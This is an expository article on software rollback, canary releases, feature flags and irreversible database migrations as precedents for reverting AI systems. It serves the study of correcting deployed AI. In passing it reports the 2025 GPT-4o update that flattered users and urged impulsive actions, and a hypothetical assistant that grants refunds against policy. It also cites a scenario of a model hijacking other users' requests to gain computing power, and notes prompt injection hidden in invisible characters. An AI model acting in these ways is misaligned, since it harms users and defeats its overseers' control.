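# Software rollback and irreversible database migrations as precedents for reverting AI systems

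## What a software rollback restores and what it leaves behind

In software engineering, a rollback puts an earlier version of a program back into service after a newer one proves faulty. Companies that run online services release new versions often, some many times a day, and keep the old ones so that they can go back within minutes. AI developers have adopted both the word and the practice. How well it works for them depends on what a rollback changes and what it leaves unchanged, which takes some work to determine even for ordinary programs.

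### Version, state and effects

A version is a stored copy of what runs, such as a program's code and its configuration (the settings that control how the code behaves). Running the program does not change this copy. State is data that the running program writes and later depends on, such as a shop's record of its orders. Programs also affect people and other systems, for example by sending an email or charging a bank card.

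A rollback changes only which version of a program is running. For example, a program that shrinks photographs might take a picture, return a smaller one and store nothing. Engineers call such code stateless. If version 2 returns blurred pictures, the operator can restore version 1, and the next picture will be sharp. Nobody has to understand the bug first, which is much of the appeal when a service is failing. Pictures that people downloaded in the meantime stay blurred, but version 2 leaves nothing behind on the operator's own machines.

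A shop's ordering program is harder to roll back. Suppose version 2 adds the wrong tax to orders for two days before the shop returns to version 1. New orders then get the right tax, but the incorrect orders remain in the database and customers have already received the invoices. If version 2 also changed how the database stores orders, version 1 may not be able to read them at all.

Engineers have two other remedies. They can restore stored data to an earlier state, usually from a backup. Sunday's backup has no wrong tax amounts, but it also lacks the orders from Monday and Tuesday, so restoring it discards good data along with bad. Engineers can also roll forward, which means fixing the fault in a new release. In this case, they would release a version 3 that computes the tax correctly, perhaps with a script to correct the bad orders. Rolling forward keeps all the data, but the fault continues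 while somebody finds the cause and writes the fix. A team may combine these remedies, rolling back the code within minutes and then spending a week correcting the orders.

### The parts of an AI system

A chat assistant is partly an ordinary program. Its code receives a customer's message, adds a system prompt, sends both to a language model and acts on what the model returns. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a system prompt as a predefined set of instructions that guides a model's behaviour, often by setting its tone or rules. System prompts are text, so engineers can store and replace them as they do code.

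The model itself consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Engineers call a saved copy of the weights a checkpoint. In most products the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so a week of conversations leaves the file unchanged, and an operator can replace one model's file with another's. In this respect weights resemble stateless code. However, some companies train a model further on what its users wrote, which changes the weights. Unlike code, weights contain no faulty line that an engineer could find and correct, which makes rolling forward slower and rolling back more tempting.

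Because use does not change the weights, a model on its own starts each session with no knowledge of the last one. Developers therefore add external memory, which is text or records that the system stores outside the weights and reads in later sessions. To find the right note among thousands, the program usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they share no words, as with "My parcel never came" and "delivery missing". A search index holds one embedding for each note. When a customer writes in, the program computes the embedding of the message and fetches the notes with the most similar embeddings. Embeddings are meaningful only relative to the model that produced them, so the index, unlike the notes' plain text, depends on a particular model version.

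Many assistants also issue refunds, send messages and cancel orders. The operator cannot undo these actions by swapping files, because the results lie with banks, carriers and customers.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools), makes a similar division, but into two parts instead of the shop example's three. E is the agent's context, meaning the text in front of the model at a given moment, and W is the changes the agent's actions have made in the world. The paper treats E as always reversible, since the context can be cut back to an earlier length. That seems fair for a single task, but cutting back notes that outlive the task also discards whatever the system got right in the meantime.

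### A change of model on Monday

Suppose a retailer switches its customer-service assistant from model A to model B on Monday. All week B answers customers, writes notes about them and issues refunds. On Friday a supervisor finds that B has granted refunds that company policy does not allow, and that some of its notes describe customers as entitled to them. The retailer still has model A and switches back to it.

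| Part of the assistant | What happened from Monday to Friday | What putting model A back does |
|---|---|---|
| Code and prompt | Engineers reworded the prompt to suit B | Brings back the old prompt, if the retailer kept it with A |
| Weights | B's weights took the place of A's; use changed neither | Brings back A's weights |
| External memory and search index | B added notes, and the program added their embeddings | Nothing |
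| Actions | B paid refunds and wrote to customers | Nothing |

The rollback takes minutes, and model B grants no more refunds. But on Friday afternoon a customer writes in, the program fetches a note that she is entitled to a refund, and model A, which never had the fault, issues it.

The retailer could also restore the memory to Sunday night. That would remove the bad notes, but also Wednesday's change of address and the assistant's record of every refund that B paid. A customer who already has her refund could then ask for it again and be paid twice.

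### Why developers want a way back

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made an early and detailed case for being able to withdraw a model after release. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and were concerned with catastrophic risks. They argued that testing before release would not be enough, because tests miss some dangers and people find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to tools. They therefore said a developer needs five kinds of "deployment corrections": restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. They placed these within a four-stage process modelled on incident response in cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

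Going back to an earlier model is part of preparation, not one of the five kinds. It is a fallback, like non-AI software and human operators, for customers who cannot do without the service. One example uses it more widely. When a developer finds evidence that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, it keeps the current model available to a short list of safety-critical users and moves everybody else to the previous generation until it has dealt with the problem.

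O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that a developer or its partners serve through an API, the interface through which other programs send requests, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on weights that the public has downloaded. If the pathogen design has already circulated, switching models cannot contain it. O'Brien and colleagues also expected withdrawals to become harder as models spread to more users and more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either.

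*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) says that shutdown, and any correction that modifies the underlying model, is "at odds with" keeping a model stable and backward-compatible so that whatever others have built on it keeps working. The paper focuses particularly on researchers, who need an unchanged model to reproduce a result. Businesses face the same conflict. A firm that has tuned its product to model B faces a second unplanned change when B is withdrawn on Friday, and if B had run for a year, that change could harm the firm more than the fault did.

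Developers still roll back AI models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of behavior that *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes as "overly flattering or agreeable". According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they rolled forward by changing the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began rolling back to the previous version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

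The checks before release had missed the fault. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also saw cases in which users' stored memory made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The account describes the return of the model but does not mention any change to what ChatGPT had saved to memory while the faulty version was running.

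Official bodies ask for more than the return of a model. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that organisations running AI systems make sure they can restore a "known good state". The code marks this recommendation with "should", whereas version control and a tested recovery plan are requirements, marked with "shall". According to AI News, a trade publication, the ETSI standard requires recovery plans that secure a return to such a state after an attack. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in five countries. The guidance, as TinyFish quotes it, advises organisations to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

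Few agents support rollback, if the research literature is a fair sample. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. The survey distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. It found the last of these rarer still. If an operator learned that an agent had acted irreversibly on a record planted by an attacker, the vast majority of the surveyed systems would provide no defined set of decisions to repair and no way back to a known good state.

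### The argument in six premises

The demand for a known good state rests on an argument by analogy that operators can revert an AI system in the same way engineers revert code. Reversion here means returning the whole system, including its weights, memory and configuration, to an earlier known condition. The retailer can do that on Friday only if six conditions are met.

1. **The earlier version still exists and can run.** The retailer, or the company that supplies its models, has kept model A along with the prompt and code that go with it.
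2. **Somebody notices the fault while the way back is open.** Five days may be soon enough. After a year, A may have gone and other systems may depend on B.
3. **The earlier version can use what the later one wrote.** Model A has to work with B's notes, and the search index has to work with whatever model now computes the embeddings.
4. **The operator can remove the harmful changes without losing the rest.** The false entitlements go and Wednesday's change of address stays.
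5. **All parts return to the same moment.** A memory from Sunday beside a payment ledger from Friday invites a second refund.
6. **The operator can undo the effects outside the system or make them good.** Somebody has to recover the refunds, or decide to bear the cost, and write to the customers whom B misinformed.

The photograph program is almost effortless to roll back. It writes nothing, so it leaves no later data for version 1 to read, no harmful records to pick out and no separate stores to synchronize. The operator needs the old version and prompt notice of the fault, and can usually tolerate a few blurred pictures. OpenAI had both in April 2025, when the previous GPT-4o was still available and staff noticed the fault within two days. That episode is good evidence that a developer can restore an earlier model, but much weaker evidence about a system whose memory and actions matter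 as much as the retailer's.

Some recent research systems restore more than the model. *AgentRewind* (2026) helps an agent recover from mistakes partway through a long task by restoring both its context and its environment to a checkpoint, while carrying forward information from the failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also restores the environment and keeps the lessons. In one of its failure cases, the agent misjudged why an attempt had failed and saved that misjudgement to memory, where it kept doing harm even after the system had restored the environment to a suitable point. The retailer's bad notes would also keep doing harm after a rollback. Both systems rely on environments that they can checkpoint, and a retailer cannot checkpoint its customers' bank accounts.

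The six premises also rest on the assumption that the earlier state was good. O'Brien and colleagues write that a developer that cannot tell whether going back would help may have to withdraw previous versions too. In one of their scenarios, a company finds that its model has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and it refuses to bring back any older model until it has checked whether that model could do the same. If model A had also been granting refunds against policy, only less often, the retailer could satisfy all six premises and still have the fault it had on Sunday.

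## Blue-green deployments, canary releases and feature flags

Two of the six premises concern the old version by itself. It must still be runnable (premise 1), and somebody must notice the new version's fault while the operator can still go back (premise 2). Operators of online services had routines for both long before they served language models. They keep the old version ready beside the new one, try the new one on a few users first, and put new features behind settings they can turn off.

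### Two environments and a switch

In a blue-green deployment, the operator keeps two complete copies of a service, as alike as possible, behind a router that sends users' requests to one of them. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010) describes the steps. Suppose the blue copy is live and runs version 1. Engineers install version 2 on the green copy, which users can't reach yet, and do their final testing there. Then they switch the router so that all requests go to green and blue stands idle. If version 2 turns out to be faulty, they switch the router back. If it works well, they prepare version 3 on blue.

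Operators can switch back within seconds because the old environment is still running unchanged, according to arc42's *Blue-green deployment*. Google's *Canarying Releases* says this approach uses twice the resources of a more traditional deployment. Blue-green deployments also let operators regularly practice disaster recovery, since they would use the same switch to move users to a standby copy.

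Data makes it harder to switch back. If each copy has its own database, an order a customer placed on green does not exist on blue. Redgate, which sells database tools, warns that once users have written new data to green, the operator cannot switch back without risking data loss or inconsistency. *Blue Green Deployment* offers two partial remedies. The operator can send every transaction to both copies to keep blue current, or make the service read-only around the switch, so that customers can browse but not order until the obvious faults have had time to appear.

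In a blue-green deployment, the two copies of the system can share one database, but then each version has to work with records the other has written. An incompatible database change made for the new version can break the old one while it is still serving customers. Engineers therefore change the database first, to a form that works with both versions, and then release the new program. Canary releases and feature flags require the same compatibility because they also run old and new code on shared data.

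### A small share of traffic first

A blue-green switch exposes every user to the new version at once. Engineers then have to compare the periods before and after the switch, which Google considers risky because users behave differently on a Monday than on a weekend, whatever version is running.

A canary release avoids both problems. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which succumbed to gas before the miners did. As *Canary Release* (2014) describes the technique, engineers first install the new version on some of the servers without sending any users to it. They then route a few users there, such as a random sample or the company's own employees, and watch for problems. If something goes wrong, they route those users back to the old version. Otherwise, they add servers and users until everybody has the new one.

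Users on version 1 serve as the control group. In Google's worked example, the new version, the canary, fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so errors affect 1% of all requests, compared with 20% in a full release. An engineer who watches only the total might mistake that 1% for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for each version. The canary's 20% error rate is then easy to see beside version 1's rate of almost zero. A program can compare the two rates and stop the release without waiting for a person.

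Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. This figure may be too high, since Davidovich works at Waze and the article recommends a tool for running canaries. Even if it is accurate, other defences would have to deal with the remaining three quarters.

How well a canary release works depends largely on what engineers measure. Google recommends at most about a dozen metrics, chosen because they track problems that users would notice. In its example of a web service that looks up prices, the best two are error codes and response time. Neither helps much with a language model, because a wrong answer comes back with the same success code as a right one, and just as fast. A person or another model has to judge the text, which is slower and less certain than counting errors.

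Canary and control can also affect each other. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the canary, the canary's reply changes what the user asks next, and the second request goes to the control. If both groups get worse together, comparing them shows no difference, so Google advises also checking against fixed targets. In the retailer's assistant, the models would affect each other through shared memory, because model A would read notes that model B wrote. The retailer could limit this by assigning whole customers to B instead of single messages. Google similarly advises that in systems that process long jobs, each job should stay with one group of workers from start to finish.

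A more cautious variant, which engineers call teeing, is to copy live traffic to the new version without sending its responses to customers. This works well for single questions to a language model, since reviewers can compare both models' answers side by side. In a longer conversation, the customer replies to the live model's answers, so the new model's copy of the conversation soon stops making sense. If the new model has tools, it must also be prevented from using them. Google warns that a billing system receiving test traffic might start charging real customers, and the same kind of risk applies here.

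### Turning a feature off

A feature flag is a setting that a program reads while it runs to decide which of two paths through its code to take. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Microsoft. Certain characters are invisible on a screen, but a language model still processes them, so an attacker can hide instructions in harmless-looking text. Microsoft's engineers wrote a function that strips these characters from a request. The program calls the function only when the flag is on, and otherwise passes the request along unchanged. If the function damaged legitimate messages, an operator could turn the flag off without installing anything.

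AWS's *Implement change* recommends releasing software with a new feature turned off and hidden from customers, then turning it on gradually or for everyone. If problems follow, the operator turns the feature off again and leaves the rest of the release in place. Some feature flags are meant to stay in use longer, and *Feature Flag* lists ones for experiments, for operations staff, and for controlling which users may use a feature. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, cautions that all flags add complexity and advises teams to limit their number. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, which no team tests in full.

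In an AI system, feature flags work for the parts around the model. On Friday the retailer could have turned off only the refund tool and let model B keep answering questions. When it brought back model A, it could also have turned off memory reads, which would have kept the false entitlements out of A's input, along with customers' changes of address. No separate part of the weights handles unjustified refunds, so a flag can't turn off that behavior within the model. It can only switch between whole models or between prompts.

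A flag also has to have the same effect in every version that reads it. In the best-known failure of a software release, a flag had different effects in different versions.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a software change at Knight, an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Knight had software that received customers' orders and filled them by sending smaller orders to exchanges. In July 2012 its engineers added code for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, due to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on.

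Power Peg also had an undetected defect. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting elsewhere in the program, which meant that Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything started it again, and they did not retest it.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person check. A canary release reveals only the faults its traffic triggers, and the gradual rollout did not expose this one, probably because orders carrying the flag could not arrive until the exchange's program opened on 1 August.

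On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. (The SEC's (2013) press release gives more than 4 million as the number of orders, but the legal document gives it as the number of completed trades.) Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

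While the orders were going out, Knight's staff tried a rollback that made matters worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old code, including Power Peg, on all eight. Customers' orders still carried the flag that started Power Peg in the old code. The SEC found that further orders then triggered the same fault on those seven servers as on the eighth.

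The rollback restored the code that had run on those servers before the release, apparently without trouble. But the orders had changed since then, and the rollback did not change them back. Knight could have stopped setting the flag before it removed the new code. Using a new flag for the new feature would have helped more, because the old code would have had no instructions for it. Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no guidance for its technicians on when to do that.

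Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an engineer's line-by-line commentary, argues that nobody should read the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The order compares Knight's conduct with a rule, leaves out what the staff could see and why they chose as they did, and records findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. The commentary also treats the attempted rollback as unsurprising, and it probably was, since the engineers were returning to the last version known to work. This objection bears on blame but doesn't change the technical sequence, in which the engineers restored a version that had worked with the data it received at the time.

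Knight's staff also missed early signs of the fault. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of the firm's systems sent them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The retailer could repeat Knight's mistake without using a feature flag. Suppose its refund tool originally took amounts in cents, and engineers changed it to take euros the same week they introduced model B, with a new prompt to match. On Friday they bring back model A and its prompt but forget to revert the tool. Model A still sends amounts in cents, so for a refund of 40 euros it sends 4000, and the customer receives 4,000 euros.

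### What an old model needs in order to run

Frozen model weights can be versioned about as exactly as any software. Use does not alter them, and an operator can check that an archived copy matches the original number for number. A developer that keeps the weights can switch between models much as it switches between blue and green environments. But running a model also requires suitable hardware and other software to load the weights, feed in a prompt and pick words from the probabilities the model computes. A change to the hardware, the prompt or any of this software can change the answers even when the weights stay the same.

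In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, these bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system select lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as blaming "infrastructure bugs alone".

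An earlier notice from the company, which Willison also quotes, describes the rollback of a new release of the inference stack, the software that runs the model. The release had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. Anthropic restored the previous version, then found the same problem in the older Claude Opus 4.0 and began a rollback there too. An operator who responded to the complaints by switching from 4.1 back to 4.0 would have moved users from one affected model to another.

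The bugs were also hard to recognise because they looked at first like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which also reports that commentators pointed to the difficulty of serving one model on three kinds of hardware. For premise 1, then, the whole combination that engineers tested has to be kept: weights, serving software, hardware, prompt and settings. A retailer that rents its model depends on the supplier to keep most of this.

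### What operators of AI services roll back

Chen and colleagues provide the best figures on how often rollback helps in practice. They studied incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services, which host GPT and other models. For the most severe incidents, they read the engineers' notes and classified the main step that resolved each one.

| What ended the incident | Share of severe incidents |
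|---|---|
| Improvised measures, such as blocking an abusive user | 22.4% |
| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Correcting or changing the configuration | 13.0% |
| Repairing or adding infrastructure | 12.1% |
| Action by a partner or customer | 10.0% |
| Fixing the code | 7.6% |

Rollback was about twice as common as fixing the code, although bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents. Chen and colleagues explain that on-call engineers prefer whatever works quickly. The 15.2% consists of 8.9% in which engineers returned to earlier code or libraries and 6.3% in which they undid a configuration change. In one case, new code for running models was incompatible with the code for fine-tuning them (training them further for a customer), so engineers moved users in some regions back to the previous inference engine.

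Neither category mentions going back to earlier model weights. The closest example is under customer action, where Microsoft's engineers sometimes advised customers to switch to a stable model. So the figure is evidence for rolling back the ordinary software around a model, but it is little evidence for rolling back the model itself, which a cloud host has less reason to do than a developer that trains new versions.

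The study's findings on premise 2 are discouraging. People, including customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in the AI services, against 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic monitors caught the rest, and 11.0% of their alarms were false, against 3.8% in the other services. It was often users who reported bad output from a model. AI incidents also took about 70% longer on average to bring under control. Part of the gap may reflect immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring may also have improved since early 2024.

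### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is the clearest public case of a developer going back to earlier weights. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. The update had passed checks that included something close to a canary release, and OpenAI has explained why those checks did not stop it.

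The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small user trial was an A/B test, in which other users kept the old model for comparison. The expert testers who had misgivings worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called that "the wrong call".

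A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged the test partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had introduced training on the same kind of feedback, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. It thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on those ratings, and adding more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

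The return to the old model took about 24 hours, whereas a blue-green switch takes seconds. OpenAI says it moved slowly out of caution. A shortage of machines may also have contributed, because keeping a second full copy of a service as large as ChatGPT idle would be very expensive, but OpenAI does not discuss that. The change to the system prompt on Sunday night worked much like a feature flag, quickly but only partially.

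The update also included changes meant to help the model use memory better, and the rollback presumably removed them. But the earlier model could still read, on Tuesday, any note saved that weekend that recorded a user's flattered view of himself. OpenAI had seen stored memories worsen the flattery in some cases.

The rollback could not undo the conversations people had already had. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone the model encouraged on Saturday to break with his family would not have learned from Monday's rollback that the advice was poor. OpenAI reports no such cases. Because it expected a subtle change, it had not announced the update in advance, so users had little reason to treat that weekend's advice differently.

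OpenAI's promised remedies included testing for sycophancy before release, letting qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good, and considering an extra trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. These volunteers would be a canary group that could describe problems nobody had thought to measure.

### How rare or slow a fault a canary can reveal

Even a good measure needs enough conversations to detect a fault. Thoughtworks' *1% canary* recommends starting with a very small share of users, say 1%. For an assistant with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% canary would cover 100,000 of them. If a fault appears at random in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it doesn't appear in any of n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance that it appears at least once, (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, so n must be about 3/p.

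| How often the fault occurs | Expected cases per day in the canary | Time for a 95% chance of one case | Expected cases per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 10 | about 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 30 days | 10 |

*Canary Release* suggests that a canary should finish within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may take days. In a canary that short, the operator would probably see a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 but would almost certainly miss one that occurs in one in a million. After full release, the rarer fault would occur ten times a day, which would matter little if the fault were a clumsy phrase but a great deal if it were helping somebody with a weapon.

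The table is also optimistic, because it counts a case as found as soon as it occurs. If reviewers read one canary conversation in a hundred, the fault in the top row appears in their sample once every ten days on average, and they need about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it. They also have to recognise it, which is difficult because one unjustified refund among thousands looks like the ordinary mistakes that model A made too.

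Suppose A grants such a refund once in a million conversations and B does so twice. By a common rule of thumb, the excess cases in the canary clearly exceed chance when they number at least three times the square root of the cases expected from A. This requires nine expected cases from A against eighteen from B. At a tenth of a case per day, nine cases take 90 days.

A bigger canary shortens all these times in proportion. With 10% of traffic, the fault that affects one conversation in a million takes three days to show instead of thirty, but a million conversations a day then run on a model the operator does not yet trust. Google handles this by working in stages, using a small canary to look for crashes and other obvious failures, then larger ones to look for subtler problems.

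Sending more traffic to a canary does not help it catch a fault that takes time to develop. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to complete one unit of work, such as encoding a video. For an assistant with memory, that unit may be all of a customer's dealings with the shop. If Model B writes a false entitlement into its notes on the first day and the customer comes back three weeks later, a two-day canary would miss the fault whether it covered 1% of customers or all of them. Emotional reliance on a chatbot may also develop slowly. OpenAI had researchers working on it in April 2025, but its pre-release checks did not yet include their work.

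Canaries can run longer when releases are further apart. Google advises running only one at a time, so a team that releases daily cannot run one for a week. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could have run a month-long trial of each, though this would have delayed every improvement by a month.

An operator who does not want to wait can release the new model and keep the old one ready to run until after the slowest fault it fears would have appeared. Storing the old weights for two months costs little, but keeping tested serving software and some hardware for them costs more. But during that time the new version keeps adding to the database and the memory, and the engineers may change the format of both to suit it.

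## Database migrations that cannot be reversed

A new software version may change the database that the old version needs before anyone tries to roll back. Premise 3 requires that the earlier version can use the data the later one wrote, and ordinary software often doesn't meet this requirement. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that the most common reason rollbacks become impossible is a change of protocol, which covers both the format of stored data and the way servers communicate.

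A database's schema determines which tables exist, which columns each table has and which values a column may hold. A schema migration changes the schema and converts the existing records to fit the new one.

### Two conditions for going back

A migration can be described as a function, m, from states of the database under the old schema to states under the new one. If the database is in state s on Monday morning, it is in state m(s) when the migration finishes. The new version then adds and changes records all week, so by Friday the database is in some other state, t. To go back, engineers have to find a state under the old schema that holds the same information as t. They can do so if two conditions hold:

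1. The migration loses no information. It never turns two different old states into the same new state, so engineers can compute s from m(s).
2. The old schema can express everything the new version has written since. In other words, t = m(s′) for some old state s′.

If both hold, there is exactly one such s′, and that is what the old version should find on Friday.

Merging two columns breaks the first condition. Suppose the shop stores given names and family names in separate columns, and version 2 replaces them with one column for full names.

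| Given name | Family name | Full name after the migration |
|---|---|---|
| José Martín | Ruiz | José Martín Ruiz |
| José | Martín Ruiz | José Martín Ruiz |

A script that splits full names at the last space gets the second customer's name wrong, one that splits at the first space gets the first customer's wrong, and no rule gets both right. Most customers have simpler names that would be split correctly, which makes the errors harder to find. The information is lost as soon as the migration deletes the two old columns, even if version 2 never writes a record.

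Adding a status breaks the second condition. Suppose version 1 marks orders as paid, shipped or returned, and version 2 adds "partly returned" for customers who keep some of the goods. This migration changes no existing order, so the first condition holds. The damage from reverting depends on how long version 2 has been running. If the shop reverts to version 1 before anybody returns part of an order, it loses nothing. Once forty orders have the new status, version 1 has no code to handle them, and it might stop with an error or leave them out of its reports. A script could change them all to "returned", but then version 1 might refund the full price. If the script changed them to "shipped", customers who had sent goods back would get nothing.

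A change that meets both conditions can still be unsafe to roll back, because the old version has to work with the data as it now stands. In one of AWS's examples, a new version compresses data before writing it to disk. The compression is lossless, so engineers could restore every record exactly. But the old version can't decompress data, so it fails on the first compressed record it reads. Engineers would have to convert the data before rolling back, while the fault that prompted the rollback continued.

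### Down migrations

Many teams write each migration as a pair of scripts, an "up" script that makes the change and a "down" script that reverses it. The down script often cannot restore data that the up script deleted. For example, if the up script deletes a column of loyalty-card numbers, the down script can create a column with the same name and type, but it will be empty. Version 1 then starts normally, because every column it uses exists, but it treats all customers as if they had no card. A check that compares only the structure of the database would not detect the loss.

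If the up script adds a column, the down script deletes it, along with everything version 2 of the program stored there. An engineer who runs the down script to get the old version working may destroy the only copy of a week's data.

The shop can recover deleted card numbers only from a copy, such as a backup or an event log. A careful engineer copies the column to a separate table before deleting it, to avoid restoring a whole backup later. That preserves the numbers of existing customers, but not of people who join afterwards. Leena S N, an engineer who gave a conference talk on the problem, calls changing a schema "scary" because it is hard to undo, and recommends making large changes in stages.

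### Expand, migrate, contract

The staged method has several names, including expand and contract, and parallel change. Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits it to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a talk in 2010. Engineers first add the new structure beside the old one, then move the program and data over to it, and delete the old structure only when nothing depends on it. Each of these is a separate release. According to Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern*, renaming a column in one step works in a system without live traffic but breaks immediately if old and new code might both be running. (Liquibase makes a tool for database migrations.)

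Hodgson (2023) illustrates the method with a blog in which one program writes posts and another reads them. The writer changes first, so that it fills in both the old field and the new one. Engineers call this a dual write. Applied to the shop's names, the method looks like this:

| Stage | Columns the program writes | Columns the program reads | Can version 1 still run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand: add a full-name column | Old and new | Old | Yes |
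| Migrate: fill in full names for existing customers, then read from the new column | Old and new | New | Yes |
| Stop writing the old columns | New | New | Only until somebody adds or changes a name |
| Contract: delete the old columns | New | New | No |

The point of no return, after which version 1 can no longer run correctly on the data, comes before the old columns are deleted. It comes when the program first saves a customer without filling in those columns. Liquibase describes the old structure as a fallback during the middle phase, but it can serve as one only while the program keeps it up to date. Open Practice Library's *Expand and Contract Pattern* therefore advises teams to stop reading the old structure first and stop writing to it last.

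Returning to version 1 during the first two stages causes a smaller problem. Version 1 writes only the old columns, so customers who join after the rollback have no full name, and the shop must fill these in before it tries version 2 again. Open Practice Library suggests using a trigger, a routine that the database runs whenever any program saves a record, to convert each old-style record to the new form.

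Dual writes also work only if the program can work out the old values. If version 2's sign-up form has one box for the full name, customers no longer say which part is the family name, and the program has to guess. The shop therefore has to keep the two-box form until it is ready to give up version 1. For "partly returned", there is no correct old value to write.

The staged method deals with the first condition, since nobody deletes anything early, but not with the second. To deal with the second, the shop has to hold back any feature that creates data that version 1 can't represent, perhaps behind a feature flag. But the trial of version 2 then leaves out that feature, which may well be the one most likely to go wrong.

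### Amazon's two-phase deployment

Amazon uses a similar method for changes of format. In AWS's example, a service running on many servers stores its data as XML, and its engineers want to switch to JSON, another text format. If they switch in one release, the updated servers start writing JSON while the others still can't read it, which causes errors during the release, before any rollback.

The engineers therefore split the change into two releases. The first, Prepare, enables every server to read JSON, but they all still write XML. The second, Activate, switches them to writing JSON. In the table, V4 is a later version that no longer reads XML.

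| Version | Reads | Writes | Formats in storage | Version it can safely return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, original | XML | XML | XML | – |
| V2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | XML | V1 |
| V3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | XML and JSON | V2 |
| V4, after conversion of old data | JSON | JSON | JSON | V3 |

A version can go back into service only if it can read every format in storage at that moment. The engineers can return from V2 to V1 because V2 has written no JSON, and from V3 to V2 because V2 reads both formats. But they can't return from V3 to V1 once any server has written a record in JSON, which V1 can't read. That happens near the start of the Activate release.

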